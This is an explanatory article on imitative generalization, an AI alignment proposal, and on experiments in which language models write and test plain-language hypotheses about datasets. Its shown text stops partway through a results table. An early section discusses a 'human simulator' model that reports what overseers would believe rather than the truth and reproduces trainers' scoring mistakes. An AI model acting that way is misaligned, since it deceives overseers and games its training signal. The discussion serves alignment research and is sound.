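# Language models that propose and test hypotheses in plain language, as evidence on imitative generalization

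## What imitative generalization proposes and which parts experiments can test

Imitative generalization is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, for getting trustworthy answers to questions whose answers people cannot check. A computer searches for a text that people judge plausible and that explains a body of data with known answers. People then use the text to answer new questions, and a machine-learning model learns to imitate their answers. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, worked through a simplified version and cautioned that too many questions were open to call it an algorithm. Nobody has built the complete system. But researchers have run many experiments, mostly for other purposes, in which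 language models write hypotheses about data in ordinary words and check them against examples, and these experiments provide evidence about individual parts of the proposal.

### Why training on human answers may not be enough

A large model learns from far more data than any person could read, and it may pick up facts that its supervisors do not know. Developers can train the model to answer questions about such facts, but they can only supply training answers that people already have, and the most important questions may be ones people cannot answer. Barnes treats this as a problem of moving from labelled data, D, which contain questions with known answers, to target data, D′, which contain the questions people want answered. The questions in D′ may differ in kind from those in D. A difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution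 shift.

Good performance on D does not show what a model will do on D′. The model might have learned to report what it knows, or to predict what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers wherever people know the right answer, so training rewards them equally. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the second policy a "human simulator" in its report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In one of ARC's examples, a robber tampers with a camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, then takes the diamond. A model that reports what it knows answers that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator answers that it is safe, because a person watching the video would believe so.

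There are reasons to expect training to select the wrong policy. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition from 2022, recounts Christiano's argument that this policy may be easier to learn because it uses only information that people can verify. Barnes gave a second reason in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Because training data contain mistakes, a model that reasons about how its trainers will score it can reproduce those mistakes and get a perfect score, while a model that describes the world accurately loses points.

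Supervisors can somewhat extend the range of answers they can evaluate. They can reward answers they recognize as good but could not have produced, run an experiment to find an answer, or judge an AI system's explanation of one. Barnes doubts that these methods together would cover everything a model learns in training.

### The text, the two judgments and the search

If a person had time to read all of D, learn every lesson in it, and then answer the questions in D′, the step from one dataset to the other would rest on human judgment. Real datasets are too big for this, so the scheme instead gives the person a background hypothesis, Z, a text that tells them how to answer questions in the domain. Z might be a set of labelling instructions. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a forecasting example from Christiano, in which Z might be a few pages of models, assumptions and guesses at important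 quantities. The reader takes Z as given and looks at one question at a time.

Two human judgments determine how good a candidate Z is. The prior is how plausible Z seems before anyone considers the labelled data. The likelihood is how probable the observed labels are if Z is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, connects them: the probability of Z given the data is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. If the examples are independent of one another once Z is fixed, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, and taking logarithms turns the whole expression into a sum:

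score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

Here x is a question or an image and y is its known answer. The text with the highest score is Z*.

People cannot make these judgments for every text a search might visit. Barnes therefore trains models to stand in for them, in four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and a model learns to predict their judgments. People also judge how plausible each label in D is on the assumption that a given Z is true, and a second model learns to predict that.
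2. A search looks for the Z with the highest score, with the two models in place of the people.
3. As the search moves into new kinds of text, people judge samples of those too, and both models retrain. This keeps them from scoring texts unlike any they have learned from.
4. People read Z* and use it to answer a sample of questions from D′. A third model learns to imitate these answers and then handles the rest of D′.

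People can't sensibly report the log probability of a page of instructions, so Barnes proposes showing them two texts, or two labels, and asking which is more likely. A model can learn a scoring function from many such comparisons.

The method is designed so that each model works only on the kind of data it was trained on. People use Z* to generalize from D to D′, and the networks imitate them on both datasets, which explains the name. The guarantee covers only average behaviour on a random sample. A model that gave one disastrous answer in a million would very probably look fine on a sample of five thousand, so developers would need another method to catch it. If the models imitate people badly, the result will be a mixture of human and network generalization.

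Imitative generalization judges how well a text fits the data only by the predictions people make with it, so a reassuring but useless text scores badly. A simpler method would reward a model for accurate predictions and penalize it whenever its explanations sound suspicious, but nothing would make the explanation reflect the reasoning that produced the prediction.

It is somewhat unclear whether Z* should be a single best guess. Barnes said on AXRP that it was not intended to be a point estimate, and Christiano also wanted Z to express a full range of beliefs. A text can do this to some degree, for example by stating that about two thirds of the wolf-like dogs in a collection are huskies. *Notes on Learning the Prior* nonetheless treats Z* as the single most probable hypothesis, on the grounds that none of the concrete descriptions of the method seems to yield anything else.

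### A husky on grass

Barnes's example is classifying dog breeds. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow, but some in D′ stand on grass.

The following numbers are invented. Let D consist of 40 photographs, 20 of huskies on snow and 20 of greyhounds on grass. The search has found two candidate instructions. According to the first, a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. According to the second, a picture shows a husky if there are many white pixels in its lower half. A labeller who follows either instruction gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every photograph in D. Both instructions therefore have a log likelihood of 40 × ln 0.95, or −2.05, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

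The labellers then judge which instruction is more plausible as a description of a dog breed. They know that breed names usually refer to features of the animal, so they might give the first instruction a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the second a prior of 1 in 1,000,000.

| Instruction | Log prior | Log likelihood on D | Score | Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −6.91 | −2.05 | −8.96 | 0.95 |
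| White pixels in the lower half | −13.82 | −2.05 | −15.87 | 0.05 |

The wolf-like-dog instruction scores higher by 6.91, the natural logarithm of the thousand-to-one ratio of the priors. Labellers who receive that instruction will call the husky on grass a husky. Full Bayesian averaging over both instructions barely changes the answer, from 0.95 to 0.949. But there is no particular reason to expect a neural network's built-in preferences to match the labellers' view of what breed names mean. If those preferences favoured white pixels by a thousand to one, the network would fit D equally well and label the same dog a greyhound.

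The two instructions would still tie with 40,000 photographs of the same sort. But each photograph of a husky on grass added to D would shift the scores by ln 19, or about 2.9, towards the instruction about the wolf-like dog, and three would be enough to overturn the network's thousand-to-one preference. So the prior matters most where the labelled data don't distinguish between the instructions.

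The first instruction can also lose. Suppose labellers find white pixels slightly easier to judge than wolfishness and get 0.97 per photograph with the second instruction against 0.95 with the first. Over 40 photographs, that gives the second instruction an advantage of only 0.83 in log-likelihood, which doesn't change the result. From 332 photographs onward, the advantage outweighs the labellers' prior, and the snow rule wins. The prior's contribution stays fixed as D grows, while the total advantage from a slightly better fit keeps growing, so a sensible prior protects against a spurious cue only if some sensible text predicts about as well as the cue does.

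On AXRP, Barnes raised a more awkward competing hypothesis, which is that one should copy the output of a big neural network. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.999, this hypothesis gains about 5,000 over the wolf-like dog hypothesis across 100,000 photographs, and no prior that a person could sincerely state would be low enough to offset that. But choosing it would mean trusting a network on data unlike its training data, which is the original problem. Barnes hoped that if the network contains structure that people can understand, a text describing that structure would predict as well and seem more plausible, and so would be chosen instead. This seemed to her "sort of doable" but very confusing.

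ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* runs into the same difficulty on a larger scale. It sketches a plan that uses imitative generalization to find instructions that let people, with AI help, match the performance of a powerful and untrustworthy system. The most useful instructions might be opaque, and might just tell people to run a certain physics simulation and believe the result. ARC treats translating such a simulation into human concepts as a separate step, and expects much of the plan's difficulty to lie there.

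### Whose prior, and what kind of text

The scheme calls for a human-endorsed prior, meaning one that people would approve of on reflection. This is stricter than reproducing how people actually generalize, which includes prejudices and mistakes they would disown. One objection is that people are poor at assigning probabilities even to simple claims about the world, which is a large part of why they need science. A long Z is harder still to judge because it contains many interacting claims. The usual reply is that no better prior is available. Well-assisted people could always adopt the network's prior if they came to think it was better, and the search only requires them to judge whether an edit makes Z more or less believable. Whether people can make such judgments reliably for a text of any length is an empirical question.

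Text itself is a questionable medium. Barnes names several obstacles:

- A text that held everything relevant might take a person impractically long to read. Her suggested remedies are debate, in which AI systems argue over what the text implies while a person judges, and amplification, in which a person works with the help of AI systems.
- Searching over strings of words is hard because there is no gradient, the mathematical signal that tells an ordinary training procedure which way to adjust a network. People could instead write and revise hypotheses while a model learned to imitate them. (A language model that proposes hypotheses is not far from this.)
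- Some knowledge may not go into words at any reasonable length. Labellers might learn a breed faster from pictures than from a description, and it is much less clear what instructions would teach a person how proteins fold.

Barnes considers the third the most serious, so she also considers letting Z be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dog ears. A false note could survive if it didn't make predictions on D worse. For example, someone could label the snow detector a husky detector and still classify every training image correctly. A person assessing the prior would have to notice that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to the supposed husky detector.

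This version is close to "microscope AI", the idea that people should study what a network has learned and use that knowledge themselves without running the network as an agent. Christiano has also moved in this direction. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, about a year after the original proposal he expected that Z* would have to mirror the structure of the untrustworthy network, and in 2022 the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thought it likely that Z would end up being network weights. If they are right, experiments on hypotheses of a sentence or two test only the easiest form of the proposal. Failure in these experiments would count against the harder forms too, but success would support them only weakly.

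### The overlap with systems that describe data

An online discussion in April 2022 connected the proposal to practical work on language models. *Early 2022 Paper Round-up*, a post by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt, 2022), presented a system by Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell and others that takes two collections of text and writes a sentence describing how they differ. A long comment appeared beneath the post the next day. The commenter is evidently Christiano, since he mentions having written about imitative generalization, iterated amplification and relaxed adversarial training, all ideas of Christiano's.

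In his comment, Christiano sees a lot of overlap between the two projects in motivation and approach. Machine-learning systems learn things from large datasets that people do not know, which he considers one of the central challenges in alignment. Describing the difference between two collections of text reproduces the basic situation with models that are still quite weak. He wanted to go further and use written hypotheses to build classifiers that behave safely on unlabeled data. He also suggested reporting how much of a trained classifier's performance a written hypothesis explains.

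Despite his enthusiasm, he did not believe that hypotheses in natural language could cover all, or even most, of what models can learn. He thought they might still close much of the gap between models and their human overseers. He considered "summarizing differences" too strong a description of the system, because a sentence can distinguish two collections well and still miss most of their differences. As far as he knew, his writing on imitative generalization had not prompted the research. The resemblance is therefore structural, and an experiment counts as evidence about the proposal only where it carries out one of the proposal's steps.

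Some of the matches to imitative generalization are looser than they look. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), for instance, fits a prior over natural-language hypotheses to human judgments. That prior captures how people do generalize, but they might not endorse it on reflection.

| Part of the method | Kind of experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
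| Proposing Z | A model reads labelled examples, or two sets of texts, and writes candidate hypotheses | How often it finds the rule or difference that the experimenters know to be there |
| Likelihood | People and models apply the same hypothesis to the same examples | How closely the models' judgments follow people's |
| Prior | Researchers collect plausibility judgments, or fit a prior to human answers, and weigh hypotheses accordingly | Whether the choice of hypothesis improves or becomes more human-like |
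| Use of Z* on D′ | A person or model applies a hypothesis from one dataset to data of a different kind | Accuracy, compared with that of a model trained directly on D |
| Coverage | A person or model predicts from the written description alone | How much of a trained model's performance the description recovers |

No single experiment combines a search over texts, a prior that people endorse on reflection, likelihoods from people or from models that imitate them, and a final test on a different kind of question, which people could not have answered without the text.

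## Finding a sentence that separates two sets of texts

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents the system that Christiano commented on in 2022. The system uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to compare two collections of texts, D₀ and D₁. It looks for a short sentence that is true of D₁ more often than of D₀, such as "is military-related". This carries out two parts of imitative generalization on a small scale, proposing a text and checking how well it fits labelled data. The data are the texts in both collections, and each text's label is the collection it came from.

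### A hypothesis as a human judgment

A phrase like "is optimistic about the pandemic" has no formal definition that a computer could apply. Zhong and colleagues therefore define its meaning by what people would say about a pair of texts. For a phrase s and two texts x₁ and x₀:

h_s(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise

In practice, "people" means a majority of the crowdworkers who look at the pair. The quality of a hypothesis is its classification accuracy, the average of this judgment over random pairs with one text from each side:

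CA(h_s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)], with x₁ drawn from D₁ and x₀ from D₀

CA is the share of guesses a person would get right if, given one unlabelled text from each collection, they always guessed that the more military-sounding one came from D₁. A perfect hypothesis scores 1, and one unrelated to the difference between the collections scores about 0.5 if people have to choose one of the two texts.

This is close to Barnes's likelihood and just as expensive to obtain. Crowdworkers can't judge every pair for every English sentence, so the system uses one model, the proposer, to write candidate sentences and another, the verifier, to imitate the crowdworkers.

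### Sixty candidates and 400 pairs

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, which left room for five texts from each collection. The prompt lists the ten texts and ends with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without restrictions, GPT-3 tends to complete it with a double claim, such as that one group is more positive while the other is ungrammatical. A verifier that processes individual texts can't check a claim about a whole group. The researchers therefore forbid words such as "group" and cut the answer off at the first comma or full stop.

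Five random texts can also mislead, because the collections may overlap. To find clearer examples, the team trains a RoBERTa-Large classifier to tell the two collections apart. It then draws texts for the prompt from the 5% that the classifier is most confident about, from the top 20%, and from the full collection. Ten draws at each of these three levels, with two completions per draw, give 60 candidates. This step matters for imitative generalization because, if the classifier relies on a spurious cue, it will be most confident about the texts that show the cue most clearly, and those texts will fill the proposer's prompt.

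The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It sees sentence A from D₁ and sentence B from D₀ and answers a question such as whether sentence A is more positive. Models of this kind often lean towards "yes" whatever the question, so the system asks again with the two texts swapped and combines the answers:

ĥ_s(x₁, x₀) = ½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A pair counts as 1 if the verifier outputs "yes" in the original order and "no" after the swap, 0 if it does the reverse, and ½ if both outputs are the same. The average over 400 random pairs estimates CA, and the system returns the five candidates with the highest estimates.

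Suppose D₁ contains film reviews, D₀ contains plot summaries, and two of the candidates are "is a quote from a film review" and "is well written". The counts below are invented.

| Answers (original order, swapped order) | Value per pair | "is a quote from a film review" | "is well written" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 1 | 260 pairs | 60 pairs |
| yes, yes | ½ | 90 | 310 |
| no, no | ½ | 30 | 20 |
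| no, yes | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of "yes" in the original order | | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| Estimated CA | | 0.80 | 0.56 |

For the film-review candidate, the estimate is (260 + ½ × 120) / 400 = 0.80. Without the swap, "is well written" would have ranked first because the verifier calls almost anything well written. With 400 pairs, the standard error is at most about 0.025, which is precise enough to reject a bad candidate but not to rank two good ones.

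### Training data from 302 hypotheses

Neither model had learned these tasks, and no suitable dataset existed, so the researchers made one. They wrote ten hypotheses, showed GPT-3 five at a time, and kept the new ones it added until they had 302. These ranged from the shallow (the text has the word "yay" at the end) to the social ("supports universal healthcare"). GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each hypothesis. The researchers banned certain words for each hypothesis, so that a text meant to fit "loves school" couldn't just say "I love school".

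The researchers used texts written for other hypotheses as negative examples. A random text may well satisfy a hypothesis like "uses past tense", so in such cases they wrote an opposite hypothesis, "uses future tense", and used its texts instead. Three crowdworkers checked each text against its hypothesis and decided by majority vote whether to keep it. When fewer than five texts remained for a hypothesis, the researchers wrote more by hand. They then trained GPT-3 to recover a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that did not, and UnifiedQA to pick which of two texts fit a hypothesis better.

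The verifier is a modest example of Barnes's likelihood model. Her model of the prior has no counterpart here because the crowdworkers never had to say whether a hypothesis was believable.

### The test on 54 tasks

To see whether the system finds differences that people already know about, Zhong and colleagues ran it on 54 existing classification tasks, covering topics, political stance, grammar and so on. Each came with at least one human description of the positive class. An automatic similarity measure put all the versions of the system between 0.899 and 0.930, which says very little, so the researchers graded 1,350 descriptions by hand without knowing which version had produced them. The grades were:

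- A for mostly the same meaning as a human description ("is related to sports" for "is about sports")
- B for close but different ("is about sports team" for "is about sports")
- C for a different meaning that tends to go along with the right one, such as an earthquake and people needing shelter
- D for unrelated

Each version could offer five descriptions per task, and only the best grade counted.

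| Version | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned 175B proposer, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| Tuned 13B proposer, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| Untuned 13B proposer, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| Untuned 13B proposer alone | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Only the curated hypotheses, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

The untuned 13-billion-parameter model got close to the human description 7% of the time. Re-ranking its candidates raised this to 31%, and tuning the proposer as well raised it to 61%. The last row shows that tuning did more than teach the proposer a list of useful phrases. Allowing five attempts helps somewhat, since the best version falls from 76% to 59% if only the top-ranked description counts. The team did not systematically measure how much the verifier still helps once the proposer is tuned, but it noticed that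 the tuned proposer sometimes wrote irrelevant sentences that the verifier removed.

A second test used human judgments instead of the verifier's estimates. The researchers sorted 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia articles into 64 clusters by computer and picked ten clusters at random. For each of the ten, one researcher read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then chose the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowdworkers used each description to judge pairs of sentences. The system's descriptions averaged a CA of 0.80 and the researcher's averaged 0.77. This suggests that a 2022 model could do this job about as well as a researcher who had read 20 examples. The gap of 0.03 doesn't show that the system is better, because the test covered only ten clusters and the researcher picked the system's best attempt.

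### What the sentences exposed in real datasets

The most interesting results came from datasets whose descriptions were wrong or incomplete. SUBJ, a dataset from 2004, is supposed to separate subjective from objective sentences, and several later papers used it to test whether models recognize subjectivity. The system described the subjective side as "is a quote from a film review" and the objective side as "is a plot summary of a film". Zhong and colleagues confirmed this in the original paper, which says the dataset contains 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from IMDb plot summaries.

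In the 54-task test, the graders had given these descriptions a D because they did not match the official ones, so the benchmark figures somewhat understate accuracy. But the description that best fits the available data may be useless for labeling other data. For sorting newspaper editorials from news reports, for example, the official description, "contains subjective opinions", would work much better than "is a review of a movie".

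MNLI is a large dataset for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The team gave the system only the second sentence of each pair, which should not be enough to identify the contradictions. The system still found that the second sentence of a contradictory pair more often "contains a negative statement" or "has a negative verb". Other researchers had found the same flaw in 2018. Words like "not" and "never" are more common in the contradictions, and some models learn to answer "contradiction" whenever these words appear, regardless of the first sentence.

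For a well-known collection of spam text messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To check whether a trained classifier depends on this cue, the researchers gave ten of their own research messages containing links to a RoBERTa-Large model that was 99% accurate on this dataset. It classified all ten as spam, and all ten as legitimate after the links were removed. The finding came mostly from the much larger proposer, because the verifier could not reliably tell whether a message contained a link.

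### From one sentence to many

Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that one sentence can miss much of the difference, a limit Christiano also pointed out. The same group's follow-up, goal-driven discovery (D5), lets the user state what the comparison is for but still produces separate sentences. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, fitting statistical models whose parameters are sentences.

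Each sentence φ becomes a feature with the value 1 for texts it is true of and 0 for the rest, and a language model does the checking. Every sentence also has a numerical weight w, and the features and weights together determine how probable a text is:

p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x))

In the paper's example, "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3. A Spanish text about football has an exponent of 3, and an English text about cooking has an exponent of −5, so the Spanish text is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the English one. A clustering model assigns each text to one sentence. A time-series model lets the weights change over time, so it can detect a rise in the number of people asking about flu symptoms. A classifier uses the features to predict labels.

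The weights are easy to fit, but the sentences are harder because, as Barnes warned, gradients can't be computed for words. Zhong and colleagues therefore temporarily replace each sentence with a direction in the space of text embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents texts. They use a text's alignment with that direction as a substitute for whether the sentence is true or false of the text. Ordinary gradient descent can then find good directions.

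To put a direction into words, they sort sample texts by their alignment with it, show the sorted list to a language model and ask what kind of text tends to come late in the list. They keep the five answers whose pattern of true and false across the texts best matches the direction. Then they find the sentence that contributes least, fit a new direction to replace it while holding the other sentences fixed, and put that direction into words the same way. They repeat this replacement step ten times.

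On five collections of texts sorted by topic, where the right sentences were known, the method reached an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for simply prompting the language model for topics. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the sentences and the smaller Flan-T5-XL checked them. The method's score fell to 0.56 without the continuous directions and to 0.53 without the repeated refinement.

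The wording of the sentences improved less than the sorting. GPT-4's ratings of how closely the sentences matched the known topics in meaning rose only from 0.45 to 0.57. In a set of encyclopedia entries, for example, the learned sentence closest to both "animal" and "plant" was "a specific species of plant or animal".

The classifier was also used on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. The results showed that users preferred Llama-3-70B to Claude 3 Opus on open-ended questions but not on technical questions or ones with code, which agreed with the site maintainers' own analysis. The method is slow because a language model has to check every candidate sentence against every text, and some of the sentences are redundant.

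### Reading hypotheses off a sparse autoencoder

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) avoid most of that checking in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* by finding the pattern before putting it into words. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding using a few features from a large set. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable idea, such as surprise or food safety.

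The method, HypotheSAEs, trains the autoencoder without the labels. The lasso, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero, then selects the features that best predict the outcome. For each selected feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes a property found in the first group but not the second. GPT-4o does this three times, and a cheaper model applies each description to 200 other texts. The description that best matches the feature's activations becomes the hypothesis.

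A name never matches a feature exactly, so some predictive power may be lost in translation. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let N mean that the feature is active, C that the text contains the named concept, and Y be the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1. The separation S(C) is the difference in average outcome between texts with the concept and texts without it, ignoring the sign, and S(N) is the same for the feature. Then:

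S(C) ≥ S(N) − δ, where δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr(C = 0), Pr(N = 0)}

If a feature is active in 5% of texts and separates the outcomes by 0.30, and its name also applies to 5% of texts, with precision and recall of 0.9, then δ = 0.1 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105, and the named concept must separate the outcomes by at least 0.195. Real effects are often smaller than 0.30. The significant hypotheses about news headlines had separations of 0.09 to 0.26, and for effects of that size a name of the same quality might guarantee a separation of a few hundredths or none. The result is more useful for explaining why the method should work than for guaranteeing that a given sentence will separate the outcomes.

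On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses significantly predicted the outcome in texts it had not used, after accounting for the other hypotheses. The 2024 method of Zhong and colleagues produced 24 such hypotheses. A run on the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, compared with $69.92 and 15 hours for the 2024 method. A classic list of partisan phrases from earlier research predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and adding 33 of the new hypotheses raised this to 0.74.

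*Position* (2025) concludes more generally from such results that other methods are often as good as sparse autoencoders for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but that sparse autoencoders are better at listing concepts nobody had thought of. Imitative generalization needs this second kind of help from a proposer.

### Images and the behaviour of other models

The same division of labour works for images. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which samples 20 images from each of two sets and has one model caption them. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a common space, then scores every image by how close it is to each proposal. Checking this way takes little compute, but the score measures geometric similarity and no longer imitates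 what people would say about a pair.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In the hardest group, which included people practising yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there, its first answer was right 61% of the time and one of its first five was right 80% of the time. They also used it to compare ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built to resemble it. Models trained on ImageNet lose 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the reason had long been unclear. VisDiff's top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". Some ImageNetV2 images date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, whereas the original ImageNet images are all older. Dunlap and colleagues suggest the Instagram style as a possible explanation for the lost accuracy,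 but they did not test whether it causes the errors.

Models have improved a great deal since, but researchers still use the two-stage design. *RadDiff* (2026) applies it to medical scans, and *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to driving scenes, using the open-weight model Qwen3-VL. Both still show the proposer 20 images from each set, because no available model can reliably compare thousands of images at once.

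Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use the approach to find how a change to a language model alters its behaviour. They collect answers from the model before and after the change, have a second model propose a difference, and test the proposal on answers to new prompts without revealing which version wrote them. A statistical correction limits the share of false findings. To try the method, they secretly gave a Gemini 2.5 model one of 36 personas through its instructions, then questioned it on unrelated subjects. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the persona, and on average 65% of the subjects produced such a hypothesis.

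The incorrect hypotheses typically described a trait that was related to the true one but vaguer. They still separated the two versions with an average AUC of 0.90, against 0.96 for the correct ones, so a sentence can separate two sets of texts very well without being the right explanation.

### A score with no prior

An appendix to Zhong and colleagues' 2022 paper restates the task using the same product of prior and likelihood as imitative generalization. But their experiments use a uniform prior, so the ranking depends only on how well a sentence separates the two collections. It doesn't matter whether the sentence describes what the labels were meant to capture, describes a quirk of how the texts were gathered, or nearly repeats the label. When Movva and colleagues compared methods on restaurant reviews, the one that predicted ratings best relied on hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment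 with the overall dining experience", which does little to explain a low rating.

For someone checking a dataset for flaws, this is an advantage. The system could report hyperlinks and negations because nothing in its score counted against them. For someone who wants instructions for labelling new data, it is a serious defect. (Whether such sentences do help on new data takes a different kind of experiment.)

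Plausibility does influence the hypotheses indirectly. GPT-3 rarely proposes anything bizarre because it learned from human text and then from 302 hypotheses that people had chosen. But nobody measured this influence or asked whether people would endorse it, and it did not prevent the shortcuts.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest successor from that year and improves the testing considerably. Its system, ExperiGen, consists of two language-model agents. A Generator proposes a hypothesis, and an Experimenter decides how to measure it, which other factors to hold constant and which statistical test to run. The Generator then revises the hypothesis based on the result. For example, if long counterarguments seem persuasive, the agents can check whether that is only because they cite more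 evidence. The significance threshold is stricter when more revisions are allowed, so that a hypothesis doesn't pass by luck after repeated attempts.

ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. Data scientists who reviewed the findings judged fewer than 5% to be false, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. A controlled trial with a large consumer brand tested one set of its hypotheses, about what makes people sign up through an online form, and found an effect of +344%. Such a trial can show that a factor causes the outcome, which comparing existing texts cannot do, but this was only one trial.

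Sengupta and colleagues also give an example of a misleading rule that can score well when only separation is measured. In Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" is associated with whichever party holds the majority, but earlier methods had identified it as a mark of Republican speakers. The association with Republicans reverses in some sessions, so a reader who learned the rule from one session and applied it to another could be wrong more often than right.

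ExperiGen's prompt instructs the Generator to propose hypotheses that are both plausible and different from those already accepted. The program never computes a plausibility score, so it relies on the language model's judgment. That judgment influences which hypotheses get tested, and the statistical results then determine which are accepted.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, extend HypotheSAEs to let researchers contribute what they know more directly. They note that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party largely because some states have far more public land than others. The researcher names a background factor such as state, and the method subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcome, so that only differences within groups remain. It also gives small groups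 more weight.

On artificial data in which the relevant groups were scarce, the new method's hypotheses scored 0.73 for similarity to the planted differences, compared with 0.38 to 0.39 for the ordinary version. Experts rated the new method's distinctive hypotheses about speeches and school lessons 3.10 out of 5 for usefulness and the older method's 2.50, though this comparison rests on about five hypotheses per method and two raters per dataset. Mentioning the background factor in a language model's prompt did not consistently improve the results, even with GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues note that the method can't discover which factors matter.

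Subtracting the group average can also fail even when the researcher names the right factor. In the husky example, if someone divides the labelled photographs by background, each group contains a single breed. Subtracting the average then leaves no variation in the labels for a hypothesis to predict.

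## Searching for the rule behind a few examples

A sentence that separates two collections of texts can be useful even if it has many exceptions. Inductive reasoning tasks are stricter. A system gets a few inputs with their outputs, and must find the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input, where its answer is either right or wrong. In the terms of imitative generalization, the examples are D, the rule is Z and the new input is D′, although D′ is usually the same kind of input as those in D. These tasks let researchers measure separately how well a model finds a rule and how well it follows one.

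### A puzzle with two examples

The best-known tasks of this kind are the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side, and asks for the output that goes with one more input. The digits 0 to 9 stand for colours, and 0 is the black background. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, used this small puzzle to show a language model what to do:

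```
Example 1              Example 2
3 3 8      0 0 5       5 5 2      0 0 0
3 7 0  ->  0 7 3       1 0 0  ->  0 0 1
5 0 0      8 3 3       0 0 0      2 5 5
```

One guess is that the output mirrors the input across the diagonal from bottom left to top right. In the first example, this gets seven of the nine cells right but puts the 8 and the 5 in the wrong corners. In the second, it gets four cells wrong. A better guess is that the grid makes a half turn, which moves every cell to the opposite position. This reproduces both outputs. Applied to a new input with rows 0 4 4, 0 0 6 and 0 0 0, it gives 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 4 4 0.

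A third rule is to copy the grid unchanged if it contains yellow (4) and give it a half turn if it doesn't. Neither example contains yellow, so this rule fits them just as well, but it gives a different answer for the new input. People reject it because the exception for yellow is arbitrary. In puzzles like this, the likelihood of the examples is 1 under any rule that reproduces them all and 0 under any other, so only a prior can favor one of the rules that fit over another.

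### Rules in words, then in Python

Wang and colleagues use ordinary language to find a rule and code to test it. GPT-4 reads the examples and writes 64 candidate rules in words. Its instructions include ideas that may matter, such as counting, symmetry and one shape containing another. These hints are a rough human prior about which kinds of rule to consider.

Testing all 64 rules would be expensive, so the researchers shorten the list. In one version, GPT-4 condenses the rules into eight. In another, a person reads them all and picks a correct one if there is one. GPT-4 then writes eight Python programs for each remaining rule, and a computer runs them on the examples. If every program fails, the researchers give GPT-4 the error or the wrong output, and it revises its code for up to three rounds. The answer to the puzzle comes from a program that reproduces all the examples or, if there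 is none, from the one that reproduces the most.

The team compared five conditions on 100 puzzles, picked at random from ARC's 400 training puzzles:

| Condition | How GPT-4 reaches its answer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Writes the output grid straight from the examples | 17% |
| Program only | Writes 64 programs without first putting a rule into words | 23% |
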